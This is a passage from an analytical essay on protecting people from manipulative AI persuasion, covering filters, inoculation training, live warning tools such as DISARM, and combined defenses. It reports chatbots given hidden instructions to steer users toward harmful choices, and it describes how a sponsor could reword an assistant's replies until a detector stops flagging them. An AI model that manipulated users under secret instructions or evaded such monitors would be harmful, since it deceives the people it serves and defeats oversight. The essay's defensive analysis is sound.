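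The formula assumes that each attempt has the same independent chance of getting through, but real filters tend to fail the same way every time. If a filter misses one kind of message completely, an adaptive persuader will find that kind and get through every time after that. A persuader that never happens to use it won't get through at all.

Real persuasion lies somewhere between these two cases. One conversation can change some people's views a lot. Conversations in the first conspiracy experiment typically lasted about five minutes, and 7% of the people who heard the case for a theory moved at least 40 points toward it. But the effects of a conversation usually fade, so a single contact matters most when someone acts on it before the effect fades, such as by signing a contract, voting, or quarreling with a friend who can't forgive them. For a view that they can revise next month, the average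 over many evenings is the better guide, and a good filter does well by that measure.

No one has measured v for AI persuasion. McGuire's comparison with a germ-free upbringing suggests that it is above 1, but he never compared sheltered people with practiced ones. The conspiracy experiments offer a hint, because Costello and colleagues looked for traits that predicted how far an AI could move someone, counting movement in both directions. The estimated total was 17.5 points for the quarter of people hardest to move and 39.1 points for the easiest quarter. Frequent users of AI moved 4.2 points less.

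This modest difference is what we would expect if contact with AI gives people practice. But frequent users may differ from other people in many ways, and nobody in these experiments had been shielded by a filter. To measure v, researchers would need to keep a randomly chosen group away from persuasive AI for some months and then expose everyone to the same persuader.

### Leaks, gatekeepers and the first exposure

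A filter on the woman's phone doesn't cover her friends' phones. If the same association sponsors the assistant her sister uses, her sister, whom she trusts, can repeat its arguments to her over dinner. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that an AI could target a person's close allies and nearly everything they see on social media. It adds that people have a poor record of resisting beliefs held by many trusted or smart people around them.

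The formula for repeated attempts can be used to calculate how much leakage would make a good filter worse than the warning. Suppose again that the filter blocks 90% of attempts and v is 1.5, but friends pass on some of what it blocked, with the same effect as the original. Insulation is worse than the warning once they pass on more than about 27% of the blocked attempts. Friends may weaken an argument by garbling it, or make it more persuasive because she trusts them.

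People don't repeat everything an AI persuades them of. In the fourth conspiracy experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation and rated how likely they would be to share it. After Claude or Grok had promoted a theory, the share of people willing to post support for it rose by about 9 percentage points with each model, and neither increase was statistically significant. When the AI argued against a theory, the share willing to post support fell by 23.9 points, and the share willing to post opposition rose by 22.2. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they share when it might be false. This caution would slow the spread of conspiracy theories, but not of an ordinary opinion such as "eating meat is fine," which people aren't embarrassed to repeat.

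Insulation also gives power to whoever runs it. The meat association could pay the company that makes the filter instead of the one that makes the assistant. A filter that quietly dropped every good argument against eating meat would be harder to detect than a slanted assistant, because the assistant leaves a transcript she can reread. Even an honest operator will sometimes remove sound arguments. If the filter is a language model, like the one that sorted posts on X, it may share the blind spots of the model it is supposed to check.

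She could reduce this dependence by choosing the filter herself and having it keep a log of everything it removed. A friend who didn't share her worry about meat could then read the log from time to time. But she couldn't check the log herself without giving up the protection.

A user learns nothing from a filter about the arguments it blocks, so she is unprepared for the first one that gets through. The filter might also lower her guard, because if she sees only reliable replies, she has good reason to trust the assistant more. In the conspiracy experiments, people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade, whether it argued for or against a conspiracy theory. A harmful conversation doesn't necessarily make people wary of AI, either. Participants trusted AI more after it had argued for a conspiracy theory, and they rated its arguments as stronger than those of the AI that argued against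 one.

A correction can still repair the damage if someone notices it. After the AI had promoted a theory, Costello and colleagues told participants that it might have used false information and had a fresh copy of GPT-4o rebut the false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points below its starting level. With the standard model, it fell by 15.4 points and ended 3.2 points below. One participant's belief that the government spreads chemtrails to control behavior rose from 49 to 99 during the conversation and fell to 10 after the correction.

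These corrections had advantages that would be missing for a person whose filter had let some persuasion through. They came immediately, before anyone had acted on the new belief or repeated it to a friend. The correcting model also had the full transcript and the persuader's secret instructions, which showed what to rebut. In the woman's case, someone would first have to discover that the sponsor's arguments had reached her. If those arguments were all true, a correction would have to supply the facts that the assistant had left out, because there would be no false claims to list.

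## What each defense does to good arguments

A correction helps only if someone knows the correct answer, and nobody knows the answer to the woman's question. A defense that kept her from changing her view at all would have stopped the sponsor from misleading her, but it would also have stopped her from learning anything. Insulation can remove a good argument, and training can make her distrust one.

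### Missing voices and distrusted voices

In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* (2020), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen draws a similar distinction between two kinds of community. In an epistemic bubble, people don't hear some relevant voices, often because nobody thought to include them. Someone whose friends are all reliable professors of aesthetics might hear about every new opera but not hear that their country is sliding into fascism. In an echo chamber, people may hear outside voices but have already learned to distrust them. Members trust each other far more than they trust outsiders, and their shared beliefs include reasons for doing so.

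According to Nguyen, exposure to the missing arguments can burst a bubble, because the people in it have no reason to dismiss what they hear. In an echo chamber, exposure does nothing or makes things worse. Believers in the Pizzagate conspiracy theory thought a pizza restaurant housed a child sex-trafficking ring. When one of them went in with a rifle and found no children, the others on his forum decided he was a paid actor and became surer of the plot.

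A filter on the woman's phone puts her in a bubble. If it removes a good argument, a friend can still raise it next year and she will probably listen. Bad resistance training could work like an echo chamber, leading her to dismiss the same argument as industry propaganda even when the friend makes it. If Nguyen is right, mistakes in training are harder to undo than mistakes in insulation.

Bubbles also make people overconfident. Nguyen gives the example of someone who believes in the Paleo diet and picks trusted peers because they believe in it too. Their agreement should count for little because they were chosen for it, but it still feels like confirmation. If the woman's filter lets through mostly sources that oppose eating meat, she may likewise see a consensus that only reflects the filter's settings.

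A filter can also make people distrustful. For example, it might replace each blocked passage with a notice that it has removed manipulative content from the meat industry. The user never sees the arguments, but each notice gives her another reason to dismiss them if she meets them elsewhere. A silent filter avoids this, but it also hides its mistakes.

Nguyen's argument rests on definitions and a study of American conservative media, with no experiment comparing the two structures. Nguyen thinks distrust is sometimes justified, as it was for an anti-Nazi in Germany who thought most people were untrustworthy during the party's rise. The problem with echo chambers is that members distrust even reliable outsiders because they are outsiders.

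### Predicting what the other side will say

One way to create this kind of distrust is to tell people in advance what they will hear. Endre Begby's *Evidential Preemption* (2021) describes speakers who make a claim and warn listeners that any evidence they later meet against it will be misleading or already taken into account by the speaker. Butzer's *Against Evidential Preemption* (2024) quotes the basic form as "my opponents will tell you that q; but I say p." In one of Begby's examples, the television commentator Bill O'Reilly told viewers in 2015 that President Obama would blame falling wages on the recession he inherited, but said the real causes were machines and the cost of doing business.

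Begby thinks listeners can reasonably go along with this. If they believe a speaker's claim, they already trust the speaker to have weighed the evidence properly, so they have as much reason to believe what the speaker tells them about the other side's evidence. When they later hear that evidence, it moves them very little because they expected it. The correct prediction also gives them a reason to trust the speaker more next time.

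Begby makes the same argument in terms of probability, and a small invented example shows how it works. By Bayes' rule, an argument should change the woman's odds that eating meat is wrong as follows:

new odds = old odds × (chance of hearing such an argument if eating meat is wrong) / (chance of hearing it if eating meat is fine)

Suppose a woman is 70% confident that eating meat is wrong, or odds of 7 to 3. She expects to hear a convincing defense of it 20% of the time if it is wrong and 60% of the time if it is fine. When she hears one, her odds become 7 × 20 to 3 × 60, or 7 to 9, and her confidence drops to 44%. Now suppose a trainer has told her that an AI assistant will produce a convincing defense 90% of the time whether or not eating meat is wrong. Because the two chances are equal, hearing the assistant's defense leaves her at 70%.

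Butzer agrees that the tactic often works, but denies that the prediction gives people any new reason to ignore the other side. If a stranger says that others will defend a Supreme Court decision but that they are wrong, the listener has no reason to discount those others. The listener would have a reason if the speaker were a professor of constitutional law, but only because the listener already had grounds to trust her over most people. If she warned that other such professors would disagree, the listener should immediately become less sure of her claim. On Butzer's view, a warning about disagreement affects only how soon people take the disagreement into account.

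Thomas Kelly raised another objection, which Butzer discusses. In his example, two equally good experts are each ready to warn listeners about the other, and a coin toss decides which one a listener meets first. It seems absurd that the coin toss should determine what the listener believes. Begby accepts this, but holds that preemption still works when the listener has good reason to trust one speaker and knows nothing about the other. Butzer replies that even then, the listener has learned that an apparently sincere person disagrees, and should adjust their belief a little.

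Butzer seems right about ordinary disagreement, but a warning about a persuasive AI can be informative. When researchers allowed GPT-4o to invent evidence, it could promote a conspiracy theory about as well as refute one. If a system like that is following hidden instructions, a convincing argument from it is weak evidence of which side is right, so the trainer's claim in the example could be roughly true.

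That only justifies her in ignoring the fact that the assistant found something convincing to say, and she can still examine the argument. If it depends on facts about farms that she can't check, she has to trust someone, so her distrust of the assistant is relevant. But if she can follow the reasoning herself, as with a comparison between farm animals and wild ones, the argument is as good or bad as it would be in a book. If a warning leads her to skip this step, she loses whatever she could have learned from the argument.

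### Whether a refutation makes the difference

Inoculation follows nearly the same steps as evidential preemption.

| Step | Evidential preemption | Inoculation |
|---|---|---|
| Before | The speaker predicts the opposing argument | The trainer presents a weak form of the opposing argument |
| Answer | The speaker need not give one | The trainer explains what is wrong with it |
| Later | The listener recognizes the argument and discounts it | The listener recognizes the argument and remembers the answer |
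| New arguments | The listener may distrust anyone on that side | The listener often resists these as well |

A defender of inoculation would point out that it includes a refutation. An accurate refutation gives the woman a reason she can check and reject if she finds it weak, whereas someone who has only heard that opponents will say *q* has nothing to check.

This is a good reply for the argument that was refuted, but it does less to explain why inoculated people also resist arguments that nobody has refuted for them, as the last row of the table shows. If they resist partly because they find the other side less believable, as McGuire's credibility ratings suggested, their resistance is closer to preemption than to knowledge.

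A weakened dose can also lead people to dismiss a stronger version of the same argument. In the first example, the trainer refuted the claim that farm animals owe their lives to the demand for meat, perhaps by answering that creating an animal doesn't entitle anyone to make it suffer. The trainee may later hear a better version, about a farm where the animals live well and would otherwise never have lived. The answer she learned doesn't address that farm, but the argument begins in a familiar way, so she may stop listening because she thinks she has already heard it refuted. This hardly matters for a false rumor about voter lists, which has no better version that turns out to be true, but a moral argument may have one. The trainer could use the best version from the start, but then the dose would no longer be weak and the lesson might persuade the trainee.

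Begby allows that preemption isn't always sinister and can guide people with limited time and knowledge through complicated evidence. A doctor may help a patient by warning him that he will find frightening stories about a drug online and telling him that she has read the trials. This works because medicine has ways to check whether the doctor is competent.

### When defenses lower belief in true claims

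*Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) tested whether common measures against misinformation also make people doubt true claims. The researchers showed 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong two mock Facebook posts, then asked them to rate the accuracy of several true and false claims. The posts contained fact-checks, media-literacy tips or news coverage of misinformation, each in a standard version and a version they hoped would do less harm. The table gives the American results as differences from a control group, in points on the rating scale.

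| What the posts contained | Fall in belief in false claims | Fall in belief in true claims |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-check that emphasized who made the claim | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| Fact-check that emphasized the claim itself | 0.37 | not significant |
| Tips for spotting fake news | 0.14 | not significant |
| Tips for spotting biased news | not significant | 0.10 |
| News coverage of misinformation | 0.14 | 0.13 |
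| The same, with a note that misinformation is not widespread | 0.27 | 0.13 |

In Poland, four of the six kinds of post lowered belief in true claims, by 0.13 to 0.16 points, and only the fact-checks clearly lowered belief in false ones. In Hong Kong, none of the effects was significant. The redesigned versions did no better than the standard ones, though more than a third of participants failed a check on whether they had noticed how their version differed.

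How much these side effects matter depends on what people normally read. Suppose that a point of lost belief in a true claim does as much harm as a point of lost belief in a false claim does good. Then a measure helps overall only if the share of false claims in what someone reads is above

fall in belief in true claims / (fall in belief in true claims + fall in belief in false claims)

For the fact-check that emphasized who made the claim, this share is 0.106 / (0.106 + 0.352), or about 23%. For ordinary news coverage of misinformation, it is about 47%. Most people read far less misinformation than that, as Hoes and colleagues also point out. The skepticism may not last, though, because a week later the researchers could no longer detect any of the effects in the United States, good or bad.

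Both fact-checks improved Americans' discernment, measured as the gap between their ratings of true and false claims. No other post improved discernment in the United States or Poland, and plain news coverage worsened it in Poland.

These results don't contradict the more favorable findings of Simchon and colleagues on prebunking, because none of the posts was an inoculation. A post that announces a flood of fake news gives readers a reason to doubt everything but no way to tell what is true, whereas a lesson on one trick tells them what to look for. Orchinik and Rand's warning didn't clearly lower trust in AI. But LLMimic seemed to weaken an honest appeal about as much as a malicious one, and DiGiuseppe and Robison's partisan warning made a truthful chatbot less persuasive.

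Even a perfect score at telling true claims from false ones would not settle the woman's case, because someone can accept every true sentence in an argument about farming and still refuse to give the argument any weight. None of these studies measured whether trained people remain open to a sound moral argument.

### What a broad defense would give up

AI persuasion can also correct people's mistaken beliefs. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, August 2026) reports two experiments, each conducted within days of a shocking event. The first followed the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and included 472 Americans with conspiratorial beliefs about it. The second followed the murder of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025 and included 1,042. Some participants talked with a Google Gemini model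 that tried to change their minds, others read a fact-checked list of 15 points about the event, and a control group debated with an AI whether cats or dogs make better companions.

| Fall in belief in one's own theory (0–100 scale) | Trump | Kirk |
|---|---|---|
| AI conversation, compared with the chat about pets | 6.95 | 7.48 |
| AI conversation, compared with the list of facts | 5.60 | 6.48 |

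The conversations took about seven minutes on average. Shielding these people from all persuasive AI would have denied them the whole benefit. Letting them read but not talk to the AI might have denied them most of it, since the figures imply that the list lowered belief by only 1.0 to 1.4 points. A written version of the AI's arguments might have done better than the list, which didn't respond to anyone's own reasons. If a warning had cut the AI's effect by 48%, as in the more favorable estimate from Orchinik and Rand's study, the AI would still have lowered belief by 3.6 to 3.9 points.

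Training people to spot persuasion techniques could also keep them from considering good arguments. Almost nothing was known about the man who shot at Trump, so the model relied less on facts than it did in conversations about older conspiracy theories. It more often urged caution, asked open questions and recommended credible sources. In the Kirk conversations, it more often emphasized the harm that conspiracy theories do, arguing, for example, that unfounded theories disrespect victims and their families. Someone trained to treat appeals to emotion as a warning sign could flag that argument and stop listening to an AI that was mostly right.

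It's less clear that the benefit spreads or lasts. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, a gunman hid on his property. People who had talked with the AI had about half the odds of thinking the truth about that incident would stay hidden from most people. But the Kirk conversations had no detectable effect on beliefs about a later church shooting. Belief in other popular conspiracy theories was 3.3 points lower a month later, but the difference shrank to 2.3 points and was no longer significant once the researchers adjusted for which participants had returned.

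The AI also made a serious mistake in 34 conversations in the second experiment, telling people that Kirk had not been murdered. Costello and colleagues add that some unfolding conspiracies will be real, and that bad actors could use the same method to spread false conspiracy theories. So a blanket ban would deprive people of useful corrections, but anyone who exempted "beneficial" persuasion would have to say which persuasion qualifies.

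### Who decides what counts as manipulation

The researchers could identify those 34 conversations about Kirk's murder as errors because people can check whether he is dead, whatever their politics. A developer, regulator or trainer can decide a factual dispute badly, but others can usually show later that the decision was wrong.

Moral questions may have no such check. Nguyen uses the term "cognitive island" for a subject in which no empirical method can show whether a supposed expert is one, and suggests that morality might be an example. People trust engineers because the things they make work. Nobody can test a moral adviser in the same way, so people often judge advisers by their conclusions. Nguyen admits to doing this, and treats support for gay conversion therapy as enough to discredit someone on any moral topic. That is sensible for a person who is sure about the test question. But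 the woman isn't sure about meat, and if she chose advisers by their view of it, they would only repeat that view to her.

Some manipulation is easy to identify even on a moral question. False statistics, fake identities and hidden sponsors are objectionable whichever side uses them. But manipulation also includes exploiting weaknesses in someone's judgment, and people can't identify those weaknesses without some idea of what good judgment is.

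Suppose the assistant's rival, an app funded by an animal charity, shows her two minutes of accurate video from a slaughterhouse. She is horrified and stops eating meat. The charity would say it showed her something she had avoided thinking about, while a farmer would say it exploited her squeamishness, pointing out that surgery looks horrible too. They might agree on every fact about the video. To choose between them, she has to decide whether her horror is evidence about right and wrong. That is part of the question she started with, and a regulator who classified the video would be answering it for her.

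Leaving the decision to majority opinion doesn't solve this. A filter trained on what most people call manipulative would probably block more arguments for unpopular moral views than for popular ones, because people look harder for tricks in arguments whose conclusions they dislike. The popular view of meat would then have an advantage unrelated to its merits.

### Teaching techniques without verdicts

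Technique training doesn't require the trainer to address the moral question, and the woman could apply the same lesson to the sponsor, the charity or herself. The 12-country climate study also found some evidence that inoculation can make people doubt one side's false statements without doubting its true ones.

But trainers can still favor one side of a debate about meat without mentioning meat, because they choose which manipulation techniques to teach. A lesson on emotional language would make people warier of the slaughterhouse video, and one on euphemism would make them warier of a brochure about "humane processing."

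She may also apply a fair list unevenly. If she already leans against eating meat, she will probably look for tricks in the sponsor's arguments more often than in the charity's. Each trick she finds will then seem to confirm what the trainer told her about manipulators, much as a correct prediction does in Begby's account. Practice on arguments for her own side might reduce this, but the trials described here didn't test such practice on moral questions.

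Spotting a persuasion technique in an argument doesn't settle whether the argument is good. A slaughterhouse video appeals to emotion, but it may still be the best evidence a student sees all month. A lesson would have to teach her to ask what remains of an argument once she sets the technique aside, which is harder to do and to score than spotting the technique.

Trainers could ask people on both sides of the question to sort sample arguments, then teach only from those that both sides call manipulative. This would keep the trainer's view of meat out of the lesson. But the remaining samples would probably be crude, such as invented quotations and fake experts, and would prepare her poorly for an assistant that chooses carefully among true facts.

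## Live help and combined defenses

A third option, besides training the woman or shielding her, is to help her while she talks to her assistant. A second program reads the conversation as it happens and warns her when the assistant may be manipulating her. She still hears every argument, which she wouldn't with a filter, and she doesn't have to remember a lesson from three weeks ago.

This helper's usefulness depends on what it can read. It could detect flattery or an invented deadline from a single reply. It would have to compare many replies to detect that the assistant keeps choosing facts that favor meat, and it would need knowledge of farming to name the missing facts. The sponsor's line in the system prompt would confirm the bias, but a program on her phone can't read it.

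The helper could name a tactic, guess at a motive, supply a missing fact or recommend a conclusion. Each of these leaves less of the judgment to her than the one before.

### An interface that names the tactic

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* presents DISARM, a tool that names tactics and motives but doesn't tell users what to believe or how to reply. After the chatbot's third reply, a notice interrupts the conversation to warn that the chatbot could be manipulative and to name the kind of pressure in the latest reply (emotional, cognitive or social). From then on, a small tag marks each reply that contains a manipulative tactic. Clicking on the reply highlights the phrase and shows the tactic's name, a sentence on how it may be affecting the user, and the hidden motive it may serve. A summary styled like a nutrition label shows what share of the replies contained a tactic.

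The designers settled on this layout after watching 12 people use a prototype. The prototype had a permanent side panel listing every tactic so far, which people found overwhelming and rarely used, but they did read the tags. One participant had felt the chatbot pushing but couldn't say how until they read a tag naming the tactic.

In the main experiment, 488 Americans asked a chatbot for advice on one of eight topics. The chatbot had secret instructions to steer them toward something harmful, such as risky financial decisions if they asked about managing money. It could use any of 17 tactics, but at most one per reply. DISARM was on for 238 people and off for 250. Everyone rated how true a statement was, from 0 to 100, before and after sending the chatbot seven to ten messages.

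People moved 15.3 points toward the chatbot's goal without DISARM and 3.3 points with it, a 78% reduction. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 8 to 16 points.

The 78% could be too low. The researchers offered people topics on which they had given low ratings, and low ratings often rise again without any persuasion. If that rise accounted for 3 points in each group, DISARM removed nearly all of the persuasion. The 78% could also be too high, because warned people may understate how much their views changed. The researchers had also told the chatbot to back off when someone resisted, so it may have given up more easily on people who had read the tags, whereas a real persuader could push them harder.

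The experiment asked people whether they planned to act on at least some of the advice, which was the closest it came to measuring their choices. They answered this question and rated the advice both before and after a debriefing that revealed the chatbot's hidden goal. The table gives the averages on seven-point scales.

| | Without DISARM, before debriefing | Without DISARM, after | With DISARM, before debriefing | With DISARM, after |
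|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice was accurate | 4.91 | 3.93 | 3.76 | 3.15 |
| Advice was helpful | 4.74 | 4.09 | 3.70 | 3.29 |
| Advice was biased | 4.30 | 5.28 | 5.55 | 5.85 |
| Plan to act on it | 4.24 | 3.63 | 3.23 | 2.81 |

DISARM lowered people's intention to act by about one point, or half a standard deviation. It lowered their opinion of the chatbot's intentions and ethics by more, about 0.85 standard deviations. Warnings usually follow this pattern, but DISARM also changed people's beliefs.

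The debriefing lowered everyone's ratings. On several measures, it lowered them more for people who had not used DISARM, since they were learning about the manipulation for the first time, but they still rated the advice higher than DISARM users had before the debriefing. Learning about the manipulation afterwards seems to have worked less well than learning about it during the conversation, although people who had just called the advice helpful may not have wanted to contradict themselves. The researchers didn't ask people to rate the original statement again, so we don't know how much of the 15-point shift the debriefing undid.

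After the debriefing, both groups were less comfortable acting on an AI assistant's advice without checking it. DISARM users also became less likely to think that AI assistants in general have their users' interests at heart (from 4.61 to 4.18), while the other group's view hardly changed.

DISARM users carried on with the conversation without objecting in 40.5% of their messages. They challenged the chatbot's motives in only 4.6%, and argued with what it said about six times as often as that. Users who carried on without objecting tended to move further toward the chatbot's goal (a correlation of 0.28), but this may only mean that people who were harder to persuade objected more.

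### When the helper has to guess

Before each reply, DISARM's chatbot wrote a plan that named its tactic and motive, and the interface copied its warning labels from that plan. This is an unusually good source for warnings, and users will not get it from a persuader like the meat producers' association.

The researchers first tried to detect the tactics from the text alone. Two of them labeled 100 replies separately, and then a language model labeled the same replies. Kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.35 to 0.49 between the two researchers and 0.01 to 0.11 between the model and the researchers. A better model might do better, but there is no clear standard to train it on when careful people disagree about what counts as a tactic. So the 78% figure shows what a nearly perfect informant can achieve.

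*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) tested a helper that had to detect manipulation on its own. An animated dog beside the chat warned users when an open-weight model, one that anybody can download and run, detected one of five kinds of manipulation, including flattery and favoritism toward a brand. The 150 participants planned a trip and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that steered them at set points. One group had no help, two read about the manipulation beforehand, as in prebunking, and two received warnings as it happened. One group in each pair also had to write a response.

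Without help, people followed 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations. Live warnings with no writing task reduced this by a quarter, to 53.7%, and were the only version with a statistically significant effect. People who also had to write a response followed 63.0%, which didn't differ significantly from either figure. With only about 30 people in each group, the experiment can't show that writing does harm or that prebunking does nothing. But it measured what people chose, and it shows that a helper with an imperfect detector can reduce how often people follow manipulative recommendations.

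The warnings didn't make people better at spotting manipulation. Participants could flag suspicious replies themselves, but 80% never flagged a manipulative one, and the warned groups didn't report significantly more awareness than the others. If people resisted because of the dog's warnings, the protection would probably end when they switched the dog off.

A helper model can also warn people against honest advice. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested 120 participants and found that private advice from a second model cut the success rate of harmful steering from 65.4% to 30.4%. Helpful agents also succeeded less often, by 8.6 percentage points.

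As with suspicious readers, false alarms matter more when manipulation is rare. If 5% of replies are manipulative, and a helper catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of the honest ones, slightly more than half of its warnings will be false, and the woman might reasonably start to ignore them. The DISARM experiment can't show how large this problem is, because every participant talked to a manipulative chatbot.

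### Relying on the adviser's judgment

Someone who follows a helper's warnings has to judge whether the helper is reliable instead of whether an argument is good. That is an improvement only if the helper's reliability is easier to judge.

An auditor could probably test how well a live helper detects crude persuasion tactics. The auditor could plant invented deadlines and fake experts in a set of conversations, mix in honest replies, and count how often the helper classifies them correctly. But there is no agreed standard for judging whether a true argument about farming, for example, is one-sided. A helper that supplied the missing facts would have to judge which facts matter, so it could become a second persuader that the user trusts more than the first.

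A helper has an advantage over a filter because the user can read a reply it flags and decide whether she agrees with the flag. But when the helper flags nothing, she has no warning to check and may take its silence as approval. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* calls this danger a "protective honeypot", in which people stay in a conversation they should leave because they think something is protecting them. The designers suggest that an interface should sometimes direct users to another assistant or to a non-AI source.

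The helper should also be independent of the assistant. If the same company runs both, the sponsor only has to pay that company to influence both. An open-weight detector could run on the woman's own phone, which would also keep her conversations private. But the sponsor could download the same detector and reword the assistant's replies until none of them triggered a warning. This would cost much less than training a persuader on people, because the detector gives results immediately and for free.

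### What combining defenses could add

A time limit, a lesson and a live helper could all work against the same assistant. If each removes a fixed share of whatever the others leave, then:

influence left = (1 − share removed by limits) × (1 − share removed by training) × (1 − share removed by live help)

Suppose the limits prevent half of the persuasion, training removes 30% of the rest, and live help removes 40% of what remains. That leaves 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.6, or 21%, of the original persuasion. But if training and live help catch the same crude tactics, training adds nothing and 30% is left. Poonsiriwong's team gave prebunking and live warnings to different people, so their experiment can't show which case is closer to the truth.

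There is more research on combined defenses for social media, though it relies on simulations. Bak-Coleman, Kennedy and colleagues (2022), in *Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation*, adapted a model of diseases in which a few people infect many others. For every five minutes, the model predicts the number of new posts about a rumor from its "virality," which stands for how visible the rumor is:

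expected posts = exp(α + β × virality)

new virality = old virality × δ × e^(−λt) + log(total followers of everyone who just posted)

Here α is the ordinary level of discussion, β is how strongly visibility leads to posting, and t is time. The terms δ and λ describe how a rumor fades as people tire of it or other topics replace it. The team fitted the model to about 10.5 million Twitter posts from 454 bursts of misleading claims about the 2020 US election, then reran the bursts in the model with different countermeasures.

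| Countermeasure | Fall in total posts |
|---|---|
| Remove all posts about every rumor after 30 minutes | 93.8% |
| Remove all posts about every rumor after 4 hours | 55.6% |
| Reduce every rumor's virality by 10% after 4 hours | 45.3% |
| Get users to share 10% less misinformation | 26.4% |
| Ban verified accounts after three incidents | 12.7% |
| Modest combination | 53.3% |
| More aggressive combination | 63.0% |

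The first three measures unrealistically assume that a platform catches every rumor. The modest combination slows 5% of rumors after two hours and removes a fifth of those after four. It also keeps existing bans, adds a three-strikes rule for verified accounts and accounts with more than 100,000 followers, and assumes that users share 10% less. In the model, these measures together do about as well as removing every rumor after four hours. But nobody has tried the combination on a real platform, and the model counts posts without measuring what anyone believed.

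Pilditch, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2022), in *Psychological inoculation can reduce susceptibility to misinformation in large rational agent networks*, directly simulated the beliefs of 1,000 artificial citizens. The citizens hear from broadcasters and from each other, change their beliefs according to how credible a source seems, and cut ties with those who disagree with them. Inoculation makes them more likely to reject messages that carry signs of misinformation. The effect fades after a few rounds, but citizens sometimes pass the training on to others.

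The team compared training 60% of the citizens at the start with training 20% on each of three occasions. Both schedules eventually made the population about equally alert to misinformation. But training all 60% at the start protected beliefs better, because citizens soon became confident in their beliefs and stopped looking for new information.

The team assumed the 60% figure, which they call "probably optimistic." They didn't calculate how many people a campaign must inoculate to protect everyone else. The model may also overstate the effect of training. The team took an effect of 0.3 standard deviations from experiments and added 0.3 to each citizen's alertness on a scale from 0 to 1. The random variation in each judgment has a standard deviation of 0.25 on that scale, so the boost is about 1.2 standard deviations, or four times the effect in the experiments.

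The simulated citizens rarely rejected true messages, but this result is partly built into the model. A message carries more signs of misinformation the further it is from what the average citizen believes, whether or not it is true. The average belief happened to match the truth at the start, so honest broadcasters' messages carried few such signs. If the truth had been unpopular, trained citizens would have rejected it more often. An unfamiliar moral argument could be rejected for the same reason.

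### Why private conversations are different

The largest gains in both models come from people influencing each other. In the Twitter model, a 10% cut in sharing reduces posts by 26% because each missing post would have led to others. The woman's conversation with her assistant has no such chain, so a defense that makes each reply 10% less persuasive gives her roughly a 10% benefit.

Herd immunity doesn't protect her either. A person who resists a rumor helps others by not repeating it, but the assistant speaks to each user directly. If all her friends resisted the assistant, she wouldn't hear its arguments from them, but she would still hear them from the assistant every evening.

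A platform also can't slow or remove an argument an assistant makes in a private conversation as it would a viral post. There is no popular post to detect, and the assistant may word the argument differently each time. Outsiders could find the pattern only by reading many people's conversations, which those people may not want.

Private persuasion by an AI assistant can be easier to stop at its source than a rumor. Thousands of accounts may spread a rumor, but a single line in a system prompt can influence every user of an assistant, and removing that line would end its influence on all of them. A regulator that could inspect system prompts might therefore protect a user better than any program on her phone, as long as the slant comes from an instruction and not from the model's training.

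### A sequence that nobody has tested

Combined defenses can be used in sequence. The evidence so far suggests starting with limited contact, followed by practice against weakened AI persuasion and then boosters. No experiment has tested this sequence, and the evidence for each step comes from different people and tasks.

In the first stage, the woman would keep using the assistant for recipes but would not discuss the ethics of meat with it. She would read, talk with friends on both sides, and write down her reasons and what would change her mind. Warnings have worked best for people with something to argue from, and this preparation would give her that without requiring her to reach a conclusion. The stage should last weeks rather than years, because McGuire's account of untested beliefs suggests that sheltering her for long could leave her easier to persuade, and simulations by Pilditch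 and colleagues suggest that training should start before views harden.

For the second stage, *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* offers a useful idea, though not evidence. It proposes that people learn to trust AI appropriately by passing through enthusiasm, then disappointment, and finally more discriminating trust. In the course it describes, students see AI fail first in creative tasks, where mistakes matter little, then in factual tasks and finally in personal ones. They decide whether to accept each output, verify it or take it to an expert. Only informal classroom observations support the course, and it covers failures such as flattery and invented citations, not deliberate persuasion. Its author also doubts that a short video or game would be enough.

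A trainer could adapt this by writing the hidden instructions for a persuasive AI. This would avoid DISARM's main problem, because the trainer would know the AI's plan for every reply. The woman might start with single messages that each use one tactic, on a subject other than meat, and move on to full conversations. The labels could appear immediately at first, later only after she had guessed, and finally not at all.

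Some of the practice conversations should be with an honest AI that makes good arguments, and the trainee should lose points for dismissing them. Otherwise she could get a perfect score by rejecting everything. After each session, the trainer would reveal the AI's instructions and correct anything misleading it said, as researchers did in the conspiracy experiments.

She would get boosters once she was discussing meat with the assistant again. The video experiments suggest that these should be short reminders of how a technique works rather than warnings that manipulators exist. The boosters would also need new examples as persuaders changed. She could keep the live helper for the evenings when she forgot the lesson.

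The second stage is the most likely to fail. If the practice persuader is too weak, she may finish the course overconfident, like McGuire's students after a supportive essay. If it is realistically strong, it may persuade her of things that a correction doesn't fully undo. An AI much more persuasive than any human might also use methods that have no weaker form she could practice against. In that case, she would be safer staying in the first stage, despite what she would give up.

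Researchers could test the sequence by randomly assigning people to follow it, go through the same stages in a different order, have only limited contact, or have no defense. Everyone would then spend a month with an assistant that argued for one side of an open question, honestly for half of them and manipulatively for the rest. The sequence would have worked if the people who followed it were persuaded less than the other groups by the manipulative assistant and just as much by the honest one.
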